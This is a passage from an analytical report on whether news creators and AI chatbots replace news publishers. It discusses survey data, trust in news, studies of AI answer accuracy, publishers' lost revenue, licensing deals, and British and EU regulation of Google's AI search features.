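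The Institute also asked how far news-focused creators met people's need for news. On average, 13% of all respondents said these creators met most or all of it, including 3% who said all of it. These shares varied widely between countries.

| Country | Share whose news needs creators mostly or wholly meet |
|---|---|
| Nigeria | 34% |
| Kenya | 33% |
| Thailand | 26% |
| Peru | 23% |
| Mexico | 19% |
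| United States | 15% |
| Hungary | 15% |
| Netherlands | 2% |

The 13% sounds small partly because it is a share of all respondents, including the 73% who don't use news creators. Among those who do, 47% said creators met most or all of their needs. The Institute's chapter on creators calls this "only a small proportion" of their users, even though it is nearly half.

But people can have their needs met without giving up other sources. Someone with little interest in politics may get all the news they want from one weekly video, and may never have read a newspaper. The Institute also points out that even the 3% may see news elsewhere. So the question identifies people who could manage without a publisher, whether or not they have left one.

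The main evidence that chatbots add to news outlets is that people who use them for news are unusually keen on it. The Institute classifies 38% of these people as "news lovers", who follow the news often and say they are very interested in it, compared with 22% of all respondents. News lovers tend to use many outlets and platforms, so a chatbot is probably one more source for them.

The ways people use chatbots suggest that they both add to news outlets and replace them. The most common use, reported by 42% of users, is asking a follow-up question. People who do this have usually heard about the story elsewhere, perhaps from a newspaper. A third asked a chatbot to judge how reliable a source was, which also requires having a source. But 35% used chatbots to get the latest news and 34% to summarise it, and both uses are more likely to replace a visit to a news site.

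Follow-up questions ranked first in 33 of the 45 markets where the Institute asked about this. Summaries ranked first in Britain and Canada, and people in South Korea and Taiwan mostly wanted the news itself. So British publishers can take only limited comfort from Britain having the smallest chatbot audience in the survey.

### Why keen news readers complicate the comparison

People who are keen on news use more of every kind of source. That alone could explain why people who get news from creators read more newspapers than average, even if watching creators reduces the time they spend reading newspapers.

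Suppose a keen reader spends 60 minutes a day on newspapers' sites and someone with little interest in news spends 10. The keen reader then discovers a political YouTuber and cuts their time on the newspapers' sites to 40 minutes. A survey at that point would show that the person who watches creators spends four times as long on newspapers' sites as the person who doesn't, even though the YouTuber has reduced the keen reader's time there by 20 minutes a day.

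The Reuters Institute's main measure records whether someone used a source in the past week, so it would not show this loss. The keen reader used newspapers' sites every week before discovering the YouTuber and still does. But the lost 20 minutes matter to a publisher that sells advertising by the page.

Comparing people who are equally interested in news would help only a little, because a single survey can't show whether someone's interest changed before or after they started following a creator.

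News lovers make up 38% of chatbot users, so the figures on them also don't explain the other 62%, who are about 6% of all respondents. News lovers, the group most likely to add new sources to old ones, fell from 29% of respondents in 2021 to 22% in 2026, while casual users, who typically see news about once a week, rose from 16% to 25%.

Asking people how their own habits have changed gives more direct evidence of replacement than comparing users with non-users. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that, in the autumn survey, people who used AI for information said they were using news less, and search engines less by a wider margin. This is still weak evidence about the cause, because people remember past habits badly, and someone who was already bored with the news may blame AI.

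Browsing data do not depend on people remembering what they used. *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* (Southern, 2026) cites a Similarweb finding that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google. It also cites research that found fewer searches and fewer clicks. Both can be true because someone who used to search Google ten times a day and now searches six times is still a Google user. Likewise, even if creators' audiences still use news outlets, they may use them less than before.

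Padilla, Lam, Hollenbeck and Lambrecht tracked the same people before and after they adopted chatbots, in research that the UCLA Anderson Review describes. They defined adoption as at least one visit a week for three weeks in a row. Because people started at different times of year, the researchers could compare adopters with those who had not yet adopted a chatbot. Adopters searched as much as before for about five months. Their searching began to fall around week 20 and eventually dropped 21.7% below its earlier average.

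A survey in the first few months after people adopted chatbots would have suggested that chatbots added to search rather than replacing it. If news habits change as slowly, some people who took up chatbots for news in 2026 may not have cut back on news sites yet. But the study measured searches, and people may be more attached to a newspaper than to a search engine. People also chose when to adopt a chatbot, so their searches may have changed for other reasons. Comparing them with later adopters accounts for changes that affect everyone, such as a quiet month for news, but not for changes in the adopters' own lives, such as a new job.

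### Younger people's main source of news

The figures for young adults weaken the case that new sources only add to old ones. Among people aged 18 to 24, 52% said their main source of news was social media, video networks or AI chatbots, 32 percentage points more than the next most popular source. Publishers' own sites and apps are no longer the most common main source in any age group.

Chatbots probably account for little of the 52%, because so few people overall call AI their main source. The figure doesn't measure the audience for creators alone either, since a 20-year-old who gets most of their news on Instagram may be watching clips from the BBC. But in France, the creator HugoDécrypte reaches more young people than the leading publishers do. He reaches 28% of people under 35, twice as many as the broadcaster TF1 or the newspaper *Le Figaro*.

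In an extra poll in the United States in late March 2026, during the war in Iran, the Institute found little sign that big events send young people back to news outlets. People under 35 were more than twice as likely as older people to say social media and video networks were the best way to follow the war. They were also as likely to not be following the war at all as to be relying mainly on news sites and apps.

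Creators may not be replacing newspapers for some of these young people, because they never read one regularly. Among 18- to 24-year-olds who had not read a newspaper in the past week, 56% had never done so regularly, compared with an equivalent figure of 21% for television news. Publishers still lose them as future customers, but a count of readers who left won't include them. Replacement is more plausible for publishers' own sites, which many people under 35 have used regularly and then abandoned.

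### Two figures for clicks from chatbots

Publishers would have less to fear from chatbots if users often clicked through to the articles behind an answer. Reports of the Institute's findings on this differ about tenfold. The Institute's own overview gives 42% as the share of chatbot users who always or often click through to sources, while PPC Land's *News sites are dying social media and chatbots are eating the audience* and The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* both give 4%.

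The 4% and 42% figures are both right, but they are percentages of different groups. The Reuters Institute explains in its chapter on chatbots that the 4% is a share of all respondents in 27 markets, including the 91% who don't use chatbots for news. The 42% covers only the 9% who do, and 42% of 9% is 3.8%. The same calculation works for South Korea, where 14% of people use chatbots for news and 56% of those users say they click often, which is 8% of all respondents.

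| | Chatbots | Search | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always or often click, share of all respondents | 4% | 19% | 17% |
| Always or often click, share of those using the service for news | 42% | 44% | 36% |
| Click because they want more detail, share of those who click | 51% | 59% | 60% |

PPC Land and The Decoder therefore made chatbot users seem far less willing to click than they say they are. But the 42% is probably too high, as it puts chatbots almost level with search. The survey implies that about five people often click through from search for every one who does so from a chatbot, whereas Newman put the ratio of visits from Google search to visits from ChatGPT at about 500 to one. Part of that gap may exist because people search more often than they ask chatbots about news, but it is so large that many chatbot users probably overestimate how often they click.

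Keen news readers also distort this comparison. If they make up a larger share of chatbot users, those users may click more because of their interest in news. As chatbots spread to people less interested in news, the share who click could fall even if chatbots show links in the same way.

Chatbot users are also more likely than search or social media users to click to verify the news or find out more about the source. This may help well-known publishers, since doubtful readers may look for a name they recognise. But it may not last, because people who come to trust the answers will have less reason to check them.

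### What happens if publishers do less reporting

Even where creators and chatbots add to a reader's news, they rely heavily on reporting that publishers pay for.

Creators and chatbots can also add to someone's reading while reducing the publisher's revenue. Someone who reads a newspaper's report of a public inquiry and then asks ChatGPT three questions about it has learned more than the report contained. In the past, they might have looked for the answers in three more articles, on which the publisher could have sold advertisements.

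Colom, Murray and Poblet write in *Media democracy and generative AI a critical juncture* that visits from AI companies' software also strain publishers' servers, and that small organisations find this strain harder to bear.

The effects on readers could take a long time to appear. If five newspapers send reporters to a public inquiry and one stops, creators and chatbots can still use the other four newspapers' reports. Their audiences won't notice a difference, so the companies behind the chatbots have little reason to pay to replace the lost reporter. The same is true when the second and third newspapers stop. Once the last reporter leaves, creators and chatbots have no newspaper reports to use, and in a town with only one newspaper, that happens as soon as it stops sending a reporter.

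Some coverage would survive without news outlets. If a public inquiry publishes its transcripts, an AI system can summarise them, perhaps better than some reporters could. But someone would still have to persuade a frightened civil servant to leak an email the inquiry never saw, and then take the legal risk of publishing it. Commentary would also survive, but commentators would have fewer facts to discuss and might rely more on what politicians and companies chose to release.

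Creators could also do more reporting themselves. In December 2025, the YouTuber Nick Shirley made a video alleging fraud at Somali-run childcare centres in Minnesota. The video got more than 100 million views and led to federal investigations, despite what the Institute calls limited evidence.

The harm to readers depends on whether someone else will pay for reporting, which audience surveys can't show. If creators' companies hired the reporters whom newspapers laid off, the public might lose little even though the newspapers would still be worse off. Chatbots' answers and creators' videos depend on local reporting, so it is reasonable to infer that they will get worse when it disappears, but nobody has yet measured the effect.

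### How researchers could find out

A study that followed the same people over time to measure AI's effect on search could also answer much of this question if it covered online video and television. It would need to measure time spent as well as weekly use, to detect readers who cut back without leaving. Padilla and colleagues' result suggests that a study shorter than five months could miss the change. The study would also need to distinguish publishers' clips on YouTube from creators' clips.

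Study participants who haven't yet taken up chatbots are getting harder to recruit. In the six countries that Simon and colleagues have followed since 2024, 51% of people now use AI every week. Those who still don't use it are older on average, so they may not respond to chatbots as a 20-year-old would have.

An experiment would deal with the problem that keen readers use more of everything. Researchers could recruit people who already watch news creators and pay a randomly chosen half to stop for six months. Because the choice is random, both halves should start with about the same interest in news. Researchers could then compare how much time each half spent with publishers. They could run the same test with chatbots, much as Agarwal and Sen used a browser extension to hide AI Overviews.

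Taking a source away can't fully show what would have happened if it had never existed, because a reader who has lost the habit of opening a newspaper's app may not pick it up again. Researchers could therefore also pay people who don't follow any news creators to start. If those people then spent less time with publishers, that would be good evidence of replacement. In the experiment where people stopped watching creators, the most discouraging result for publishers might be that they watched something else on YouTube, because publishers would then have little to gain from winning the competition with news creators.

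## What the two do to trust in news

People who follow creators and ask chatbots about the news may keep reading a newspaper but trust it less. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 audience survey, 37% of people said they trusted most news most of the time, down from 40% in each of the previous three years and the lowest share since the Institute began asking in 2015. Trust fell significantly in 29 of the 48 markets, and by at least five percentage points in 19. The steepest declines were in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*.

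People trust news on platforms much less than news in general. Only 22% trusted news on social media and 20% trusted news from chatbots, though trust in news on search engines was considerably higher. Trust in the most widely used news brands held up better than trust in news overall. In the five countries where overall trust fell most, it dropped much further than any single brand's rating. Egan concluded that people "continue largely to trust news providers they are most familiar with". The finding covers only the most widely used brands, so smaller outlets may still have lost trust.

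### How trust can fall when no outlet loses any

The Institute attributes part of the decline in trust to a change in where people get their news. Suppose direct sources, such as television bulletins and newspapers' own sites, have a trust rating of 47% and platforms have one of 22%. If people get 60% of their news directly and 40% from platforms, the average rating is 0.6 × 47 + 0.4 × 22, or 37%. If the platforms' share then rises to 50%, the average falls to 34.5%, even though nobody trusts any source less.

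This can happen, but the real shift has been slower than in the example. The share of people whose main source of news is social media or video networks rose from 22% to 30% in five years. With the same 25-point gap in trust, that would lower average trust by two points over the period. The share of people who use these networks for news at all rose by three points in 2026. Even if the platforms' share of all news use rose as much, average trust would have fallen by only about 0.75 points, a quarter of the actual drop. People were also moving to platforms during the three years when trust stayed at 40%. This shift therefore probably explains only a small part of the 2026 drop, though it may matter more over a decade.

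It also fits chatbots less well than social media. The 20% who trust chatbots for news come from a sample in which most people don't use them for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news and what it means* (2026) reports trust of 44% among users and 17% among everyone else. The average depends on how far people trust the sources they use themselves, and chatbot users trust chatbots more than the public trusts news in general. A reader who moves from a newspaper's site to ChatGPT may not feel they have moved to a worse source.

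On social media, the link between trust and use is much weaker. Many people come across news there while doing something else, so they keep seeing it whether or not they trust it. If a change in where people get their news is lowering trust, the video and social feeds where creators work are a more likely cause than chatbots.

### How people rate creators and news outlets

The Reuters Institute also asked people to compare news from creators with news from established outlets. The public as a whole gave mixed answers, but people who get some of their news from creators preferred creators on every quality they were asked about.

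| Quality | Rated higher by the public | Rated higher by creators' audiences |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | News outlets | Creators |
| Impartiality | News outlets | Creators |
| Relatability | Creators | Creators |
| Ease of understanding | Creators | Creators |

Creators' audiences rank these qualities in the same order as everyone else, so trustworthiness and impartiality are creators' weaker points even among people who like them. But newspapers can't count on being trusted more than creators. In France, people aged 18 to 24 consider creators more knowledgeable, more trustworthy and easier to understand than mainstream media, according to the Reuters Institute. The 12% of people in the United States who get all or most of their news from creators are three times as likely as the general population to call creators more trustworthy than mainstream media.

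None of this shows that watching creators makes people distrust newspapers. People who already think newspapers are dishonest have a good reason to turn to YouTubers, and the Institute itself treats distrust of mainstream media as a cause of Americans' reliance on creators. Cause and effect could also run either way in its finding that people who mainly get news from social and video networks are more critical of how the news media cover big stories. In Spain, they thought the media were doing a bad job on all six stories in the survey, including the cost of living and the war in Ukraine, while people who relied mainly on television approved of the coverage of three.

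Low trust in established outlets can also be justified. In Turkey, Hungary, India and Peru, people who depend on creators are much more likely to trust creators than to trust mainstream media. In Turkey, where the government controls most national outlets, a viewer who believes an independent journalist on YouTube over a television channel may well be right.

### How often AI answers get the news wrong

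The largest study of AI news answers comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem.

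| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem | Significant factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

The title of the EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) turned this into a claim that assistants misrepresent the news 45% of the time. That is too strong, because the 45% includes answers whose main fault was giving no source. Journalists found significant factual errors in 464 answers, or 17%. Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the fewest significant factual errors. Without Gemini, the 45% figure would have been about 34%.

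The study seems to have no published academic critique, but its design gives several reasons for caution. The journalists worked for organisations that want AI companies to face more regulation, and they knew the answers came from AI even though the assistants' names were hidden. They did not grade search results or human-written summaries in the same way, so it is hard to tell how much worse the assistants were than the alternatives. Each question also began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which few ordinary users would add. But the broadcasters lifted their technical blocks on AI companies during the test and mostly avoided fast-moving stories, which should have made the task easier.

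AI answers were already improving. The share with significant problems fell from 51% in the BBC's first test, published in February 2025, to 37% in its part of the EBU study.

In February 2026, a Stanford-led team tested newer systems for *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026). They asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right and GPT-5 got 85.0%. On one later day, the researchers asked each question both with and without a list of possible answers. The chatbots' average fell from 86.9% to about 70% when they had to answer in their own words, which is closer to how people use them. That average includes GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model that did much worse than the rest.

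The chatbots rarely misread a correct source. More than 70% of their errors came from failing to find relevant material or finding a different report with different details. For example, when BBC Hindi reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, chatbots gave the figure as 10–12%, which they took from English-language pages. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and about 90% in the other languages. The BBC is easy to find online, so results for a local newspaper would probably be worse.

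The researchers also put small false details into some questions. Models that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% on these, and the most easily misled model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. In the public inquiry example, someone might misremember the evidence and ask why the former minister admitted seeing the warning. A chatbot that accepts the premise would explain an admission the minister never made.

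Chatbots did better with well-known propaganda in a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes how they put 30 questions, based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines. For example, every chatbot caught the falsehood when asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. But the AI summaries above search results did worse, according to *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026). Many more people see those summaries than ask a chatbot for news.

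The difference between the two tests probably comes partly from their subjects. Fact-checkers and reporters are likely to have written about a prominent piece of Russian propaganda, so a chatbot that searches the web can find a correction, but nobody publishes a correction of one user's faulty memory of an inquiry.

Newer models also differ a good deal from one another. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) found that four leading models had different weaknesses in sourcing, factuality and neutrality when answering questions about political news. Journalists, policy specialists and intelligence professionals set the standards, and the researchers calibrated AI judges to apply them. The factuality standard was lenient, because a claim counted as false only when clear evidence contradicted it.

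By late 2026, a good chatbot usually gets a simple fact about the news right. It is less dependable when the story is local, the language is poorly covered or the question rests on something the user has misremembered. Users are also unlikely to notice a mistake in these cases.

### Whether readers blame the outlet named

An AI error can hurt a news outlet's reputation if the answer cites the outlet. In the EBU study, 288 answers, about 11%, contained a significant error in reproducing reporting from the broadcaster that graded them. The rate is probably lower in ordinary use, because the test questions asked for that broadcaster's work. In one of the worst examples, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini quoted a lewd joke from a satirical Radio France programme as if it were evidence, and linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the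 information in the answer.

The EBU cites BBC research in which 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. People held both the AI company and the news brand responsible. A reader who sees only the summary can't tell whether the reporter or the software made the mistake, though it seems unfair to blame the news brand for the software's errors.

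The 42% is a prediction about a hypothetical case where people know about an error. In practice, many would never find out. In the same research, just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. In the Reuters Institute's survey, only 6% of people in Britain said they trusted chatbot answers about news, so the result evidently depends a lot on how researchers word the question.

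Trust in the best-known news brands has mostly held up, so there is no clear sign yet that AI errors are seriously harming the outlets that chatbots cite. That harm may come later, as more people use chatbots for news. Readers also have no reason to blame an outlet for a chatbot's errors if the chatbot doesn't cite it. In the Stanford-led test, GPT-5 cited the BBC in only 0.2% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, perhaps because their makers respected the BBC's restrictions on collecting its pages.

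### Whether fakes send people back to known outlets

In the January survey, 52% of news executives expected fakes and low-quality AI material to strengthen news media, and 27% expected them to weaken it. The argument for a benefit is that if anyone can fabricate a convincing video of a minister, people will want a source that has checked whether it is real and has a reputation to lose.

Some audience evidence supports this. Familiar brands have kept most of their trust while trust in news generally has fallen, and chatbot users who click on sources are unusually likely to be verifying an answer. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports survey evidence that people's trust in an AI answer depends on the news brands it cites. Reeves speaks for publishers, who would like AI companies to pay for that effect. Even when a citation makes an answer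 more trusted, readers may not visit the publisher's site.

People's behavior is less encouraging for publishers than their stated trust. The share of people worried about telling real from fake news online rose four points in 2026, to 62%, according to the Reuters Institute. It rose by at least four points in every Western European country in the survey, and by nine in Belgium. Yet the audiences for publishers' sites and television news kept shrinking, while the audience for news on social and video networks grew, so worry does not seem to have sent large numbers of people back to news outlets. The Institute describes this as putting "convenience over confidence". Reeves likewise found that most users of AI platforms considered unreliable answers "good enough".

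The figures on paying for news are no clearer. Australia is among the countries most worried about fake news, and the share of Australians who pay for online news has risen nine points since 2020. Britain is also among the most worried, but only 10% of people there pay. Ireland has had the largest rise, ten points, but the Institute links that partly to the decision by the country's four main quality newspapers to start charging.

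National averages could hide a smaller group of worried readers who have become more loyal to a newspaper while other readers have not. Such a group would help a publisher that sells subscriptions, but not one that needs a large audience for advertising. The surveys can't show whether this group exists. An experiment could test for it by teaching some readers how hard AI fakes are to spot, then recording whether they visit more often or keep their subscriptions longer than other readers. For now, the surveys give more support to the hope that known outlets will keep their reputations than to the hope that they will win back a mass audience.

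### Politicians and falling trust in institutions

Trust in news may have fallen for reasons largely unrelated to AI or creators. Politicians both bypass and attack news organisations, and the Reuters Institute thinks the attacks have almost certainly contributed to some of the declines. An attack on "the media" could lower trust in news generally without changing what people think of the broadcaster they watch every evening. That would produce the same gap between trust in news and trust in individual brands that a change in the mix of sources would.

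In the United States, political conflict seems a more likely cause of falling trust than new technology. Trust in news there fell five points in 2026, to 25%, and is only 15% among people on the political right. But chatbot use for news was flat, and use of X for news fell seven points from an unusually high level in 2025, so a sudden move to less trusted platforms is unlikely to explain the drop.

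People have also lost trust in other institutions. The Institute cites research showing a long international decline in trust in parliaments and governments. The Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual survey, recorded a 16-point net fall in trust in national government leaders in 2026. Someone who thinks the whole establishment is dishonest may well include newspapers in it. Political instability and divisive elections were common in the countries where trust in news fell most, including Thailand, Peru and Poland.

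News organisations can also lose trust through their own work. On average, survey respondents did not think the media were doing a good job on any of the six big stories, and they were particularly unhappy with coverage of immigration. In the United States and Australia, people thought media owners had more influence over the news than politicians did. These complaints may be partly fair, and getting rid of chatbots would not resolve them.

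Trust fell so much in one year that politics and wider distrust are more convincing than AI or creators as the main cause in 2026. The Institute also thinks worries about the whole information environment explain the fall better than anything individual outlets did. Those worries include deepfakes and misinformation on social platforms, so AI and creators may still have contributed.

The Institute could test part of this with its existing 2025 and 2026 survey data by grouping people by their main source of news. If trust stayed level within each group while the groups that rely on platforms grew, the shift in where people get their news would explain the fall. If trust also fell among people who mainly watch television news, something else must have affected them. Following the same people from year to year would be a better test, because those who give up television may be the ones who trusted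 it least, and their departure would make the remaining viewers look more trusting.

Researchers could isolate the effect of political attacks by questioning the same people before and after a prominent politician attacks a newspaper, and comparing that politician's supporters with everyone else. They could test the effect of AI errors by showing randomly chosen people a wrong AI answer that cites a newspaper, telling some of them about the mistake, and asking all of them a month later how much they trust the newspaper. The effect of creators is harder to study this way because it may build up over years, but researchers could at least pay people to stop watching creators and check whether they come to trust newspapers more.

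## Whether publishers can replace the lost income

A newspaper that keeps its readers' trust can still run short of money if fewer people reach its site. Suppose a publisher gets 10 million visits a month from search and loses 43% of them, or 4.3 million, which is the fall Newman's respondents expected over three years. If each visit averaged 1.5 pages and the publisher earned £10 in advertising per thousand pages, it would lose £64,500 a month, or £774,000 a year. That would pay for about 15 reporters at £50,000 each, including overheads.

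The publisher also gains fewer new subscribers. If one search visit in 2,000 leads to a subscription, it signs up 2,150 fewer people a month. At £5 each, that loses it only £10,750 in the first month. But it signs up another 2,150 fewer the next month, so the loss builds up even if search traffic stops falling. The table assumes that 5% of subscribers cancel each month.

| Time since the fall in traffic | Advertising lost that month | Subscription income lost that month |
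|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | £64,500 | £10,750 |
| Month 7 | £64,500 | about £65,000 |
| Month 12 | £64,500 | about £99,000 |
| Month 24 | £64,500 | about £152,000 |

From the seventh month, the missing subscribers cost a publisher more than the missing advertising. A subscription publisher's accounts could therefore look healthy for half a year after its search traffic collapsed.

The table's estimate of lost subscriptions is probably too high, because someone who wants one quick fact is unlikely to subscribe. The Reuters Institute thinks publishers are mainly losing infrequent visitors, who were the least likely to pay. If the lost visitors were half as likely to subscribe as the average search visitor, the subscription loss would take about a year and a half to overtake the advertising loss.

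### Revenue and jobs so far

Revenue has generally fallen less than traffic. At Reach, views of its own pages fell 40% in the first half of 2026, but the digital revenue that depends on volume fell 16.2%. If all of that revenue came from those pages, Reach earned about 40% more per view than a year earlier (0.838 ÷ 0.6 = 1.40). The lost views may have been worth less than average, or Reach may have sold its advertising better. Some of the revenue may also have come from readers of its articles on other companies' services.

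Some publishers have increased their digital revenue while losing search visitors. People Inc.'s digital revenue grew 9% in the third quarter of 2025, according to its parent company's results, even though Google search's share of its traffic had fallen from more than half to about a quarter. The New York Times Company's digital advertising revenue rose 20.7% in the second quarter of 2026. Both companies are large enough to sell directly to big advertisers, which a local news site usually can't do.

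Job cuts are harder to attribute to AI. When Business Insider cut 21% of its staff in May 2025, its chief executive, Barbara Peng, told them the company had to withstand "extreme traffic drops outside of our control", but it was also closing most of its shopping-recommendation business. At the *Washington Post*, Murray's memo about the 2026 layoffs mentioned falling search traffic, but the paper had also lost about 250,000 subscribers over its cancelled endorsement of Harris. Executives have a reason to blame Google, since other explanations tend to involve their own decisions.

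Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, said in its September 2025 lawsuit against Google that its affiliate revenue, the commission it earns when readers buy products through its links, had fallen by more than a third from its peak by the end of 2024. AI Overviews were only about seven months old by then, and Google had also tightened its rules that year on shopping content that outside companies produce for news sites, so even if the loss is real, AI may not have caused most of it.

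### What AI companies pay

Licensing deals could replace some of this income, but most of Newman's respondents didn't expect much from them. While 20% expected significant revenue from AI licensing, 49% expected a minor contribution and 20% expected none. The known deals suggest that expecting a minor contribution was about right.

| Publisher | AI company | Reported value per year | Share of publisher's annual revenue |
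|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | about $50 million | about 0.5% |
| The New York Times Company | Amazon | $20 million to $25 million | just under 1% |
| Dotdash Meredith, now People Inc. | OpenAI | at least $16 million | about 1% |

These figures are press estimates rather than published contract terms. The *Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, reported the value of both the Amazon deal and the News Corp deal, which it put at more than $250 million over five years. It said part of the News Corp total was credits for using OpenAI's technology, which can't cover reporters' salaries.

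A licence matters more to profit than to revenue, because the publisher has already paid for the articles and supplying them costs little. But even a deal at the top of this range wouldn't replace the invented publisher's lost income. If its annual revenue were £10 million, a licence worth 1% of revenue would bring in £100,000, about an eighth of its lost advertising.

Local and small outlets mostly don't get even that. Negotiating a contract, arranging delivery of the articles and settling disputes cost an AI company about as much for a small archive as for a large one. The company can also answer most questions about national topics without any one local paper. It does need the paper's reporting to answer questions about a council meeting that only the paper's reporter attended, but few people ask such questions, so the answers are worth little to the company.

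Paying by use would avoid some of the negotiation but would still favour large outlets. Interface cites research in which the ten most-mentioned news outlets received 80% of all mentions in AI Overviews. If Google shared £100 million among British publishers in proportion to mentions, and the pattern were the same, the top ten would get an average of £8 million each. A thousand others would get an average of £20,000 each, less than one reporter's salary. This is one reason Interface also recommends more public funding for journalism.

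### Why Google could use the work without paying

The price of a licence depends on what each side loses if they fail to agree. A newspaper loses very few visits by blocking OpenAI's software, because ChatGPT sends so few, but it loses more by withdrawing from Google's AI answers. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links inside AI Overviews accounted for about 8% of clicks. If the same share applied to the invented publisher's remaining 5.7 million search visits, it would lose 456,000 visits and £6,840 in advertising income a month by withdrawing. Google would lose very little, because it could summarise a rival's report. The publisher would therefore be better off staying in unpaid than leaving, and Google would have no need to pay it. Publishers would have more power if they withdrew together, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals on terms.

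In the AOP's survey, 41% of people said they would click on a news link in an ordinary Google search without an AI summary, only slightly more than in AI Mode. David Buttle, a consultant to publishers, argues in *Google may buy publishers time* (2026) that publishers should use the time they gain from Google's remaining visits to become less dependent on Google. Those visits do give publishers time, but publishers also fear losing them when they negotiate.

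### The British opt-out

The CMA meant its June 2026 order to strengthen publishers' position. Google must let publishers withhold their work from its AI features, credit the work it does use with clear links, and give them figures on how people respond to it. Google has until early March 2027 to comply fully. After consulting publishers, the CMA also let them opt out of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. Publishers had warned that Google could otherwise fine-tune models on articles they had withheld from AI answers.

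Under the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must let publishers withhold single pages or whole sections of a site, and can't punish them by lowering or changing their ordinary search results. A newspaper with an exclusive on the former minister's email could withhold that article and leave its television listings in. This gives it more bargaining power because it can sell access to the article, at least until rivals publish their own versions.

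Several publishers also wanted separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode. They might want a link in an overview because it sits at the top of the page, but want to keep their work out of AI Mode because it produces fewer clicks. The CMA said it had not seen a convincing case for finer controls. Google had already announced in May that it would combine the two in one AI search, which gives publishers more reason to worry about having to accept both.

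Google announced its own opt-out on the day of the CMA's order and plans to offer it worldwide. Website owners turn it on in Search Console, Google's free service for managing how a site appears in search. According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, a site that opts out gets no visits from the AI features, and Google won't consider the choice when ranking the site in other results. Publishers' sites are included in the AI features unless they opt out. In *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use*, Digiday complained in June that publishers lacked the data to judge the risk of opting out. Google's December click reports supply only some of that data.

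Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won’t Help* argues that publishers that opt out would not regain lost visits, because Google would still show a summary with links to their rivals. That seems right for most news but less convincing for an exclusive or a specialist publication with no close rival.

The order doesn't require Google to pay anyone. In January, the CMA said in *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026) that it would wait 12 months to see the effect of its first measures before deciding whether to act on fair and reasonable terms for content. If the 12 months began with the June order, that decision would come in mid-2027. The CMA has since said it could bring this work forward because of Google's changes to search. A separate requirement that Google rank ordinary results objectively, described in Saran's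 *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search* (2026), may reassure publishers who fear retaliation, but it doesn't bring them any money either.

### The slower European case

In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into whether Google was paying publishers too little for content used in its AI summaries or imposing unfair conditions on those who wanted to stay out of them, DW reported. The case followed complaints from the European Publishers Council and Corint Media, a German rights organisation, according to PPC Land's *European Commission opens probe into Google's AI content practices*.

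In July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they would use Google's AI search opt-out and what would influence their decision. Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026) said the answers could determine whether Google faces a fine. If most publishers say they can't afford to opt out, Google will struggle to argue that they stay in willingly. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* that a publisher that loses its traffic by opting out doesn't necessarily gain much control.

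French publishers have since added to the pressure. Google introduced its AI answers in France on 22 July 2026. *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a French press association asked the national competition authority the next month to make Google pay for them, citing a July ruling against Meta. On 29 October, five more groups, representing magazines, trade titles, independent news sites and digital marketing businesses, announced a complaint to the Commission. They called themselves the largest coalition of French website publishers ever to take part in a European competition case. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) notes that their public statement contains no traffic figures. The AI answers had been available in France for only three months, a short time in which to show a loss.

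Publishers may wait years for a result, as Interface says complex antitrust cases can take up to five years. The Commission took 28 months, from March 2024 to July 2026, to decide under a different law that Google had favoured its own services, such as flight and hotel search, over rivals'. At the same pace, the AI case would end in April 2028. If search traffic kept falling by 40% a year, publishers would by then have lost more than half of the search visits they had in late 2026. A fine could reach 10% of Google's global revenue, but the money would go to the EU's budget. Publishers would benefit only if the Commission also ordered Google to pay them, or if the threat of a fine led to a settlement.

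Interface prefers competition law to copyright because competition law could take effect sooner. It considers the British system faster but the European one more ambitious about payment. So far only the British system has produced an opt-out, and neither has produced any payment.

### Lawsuits

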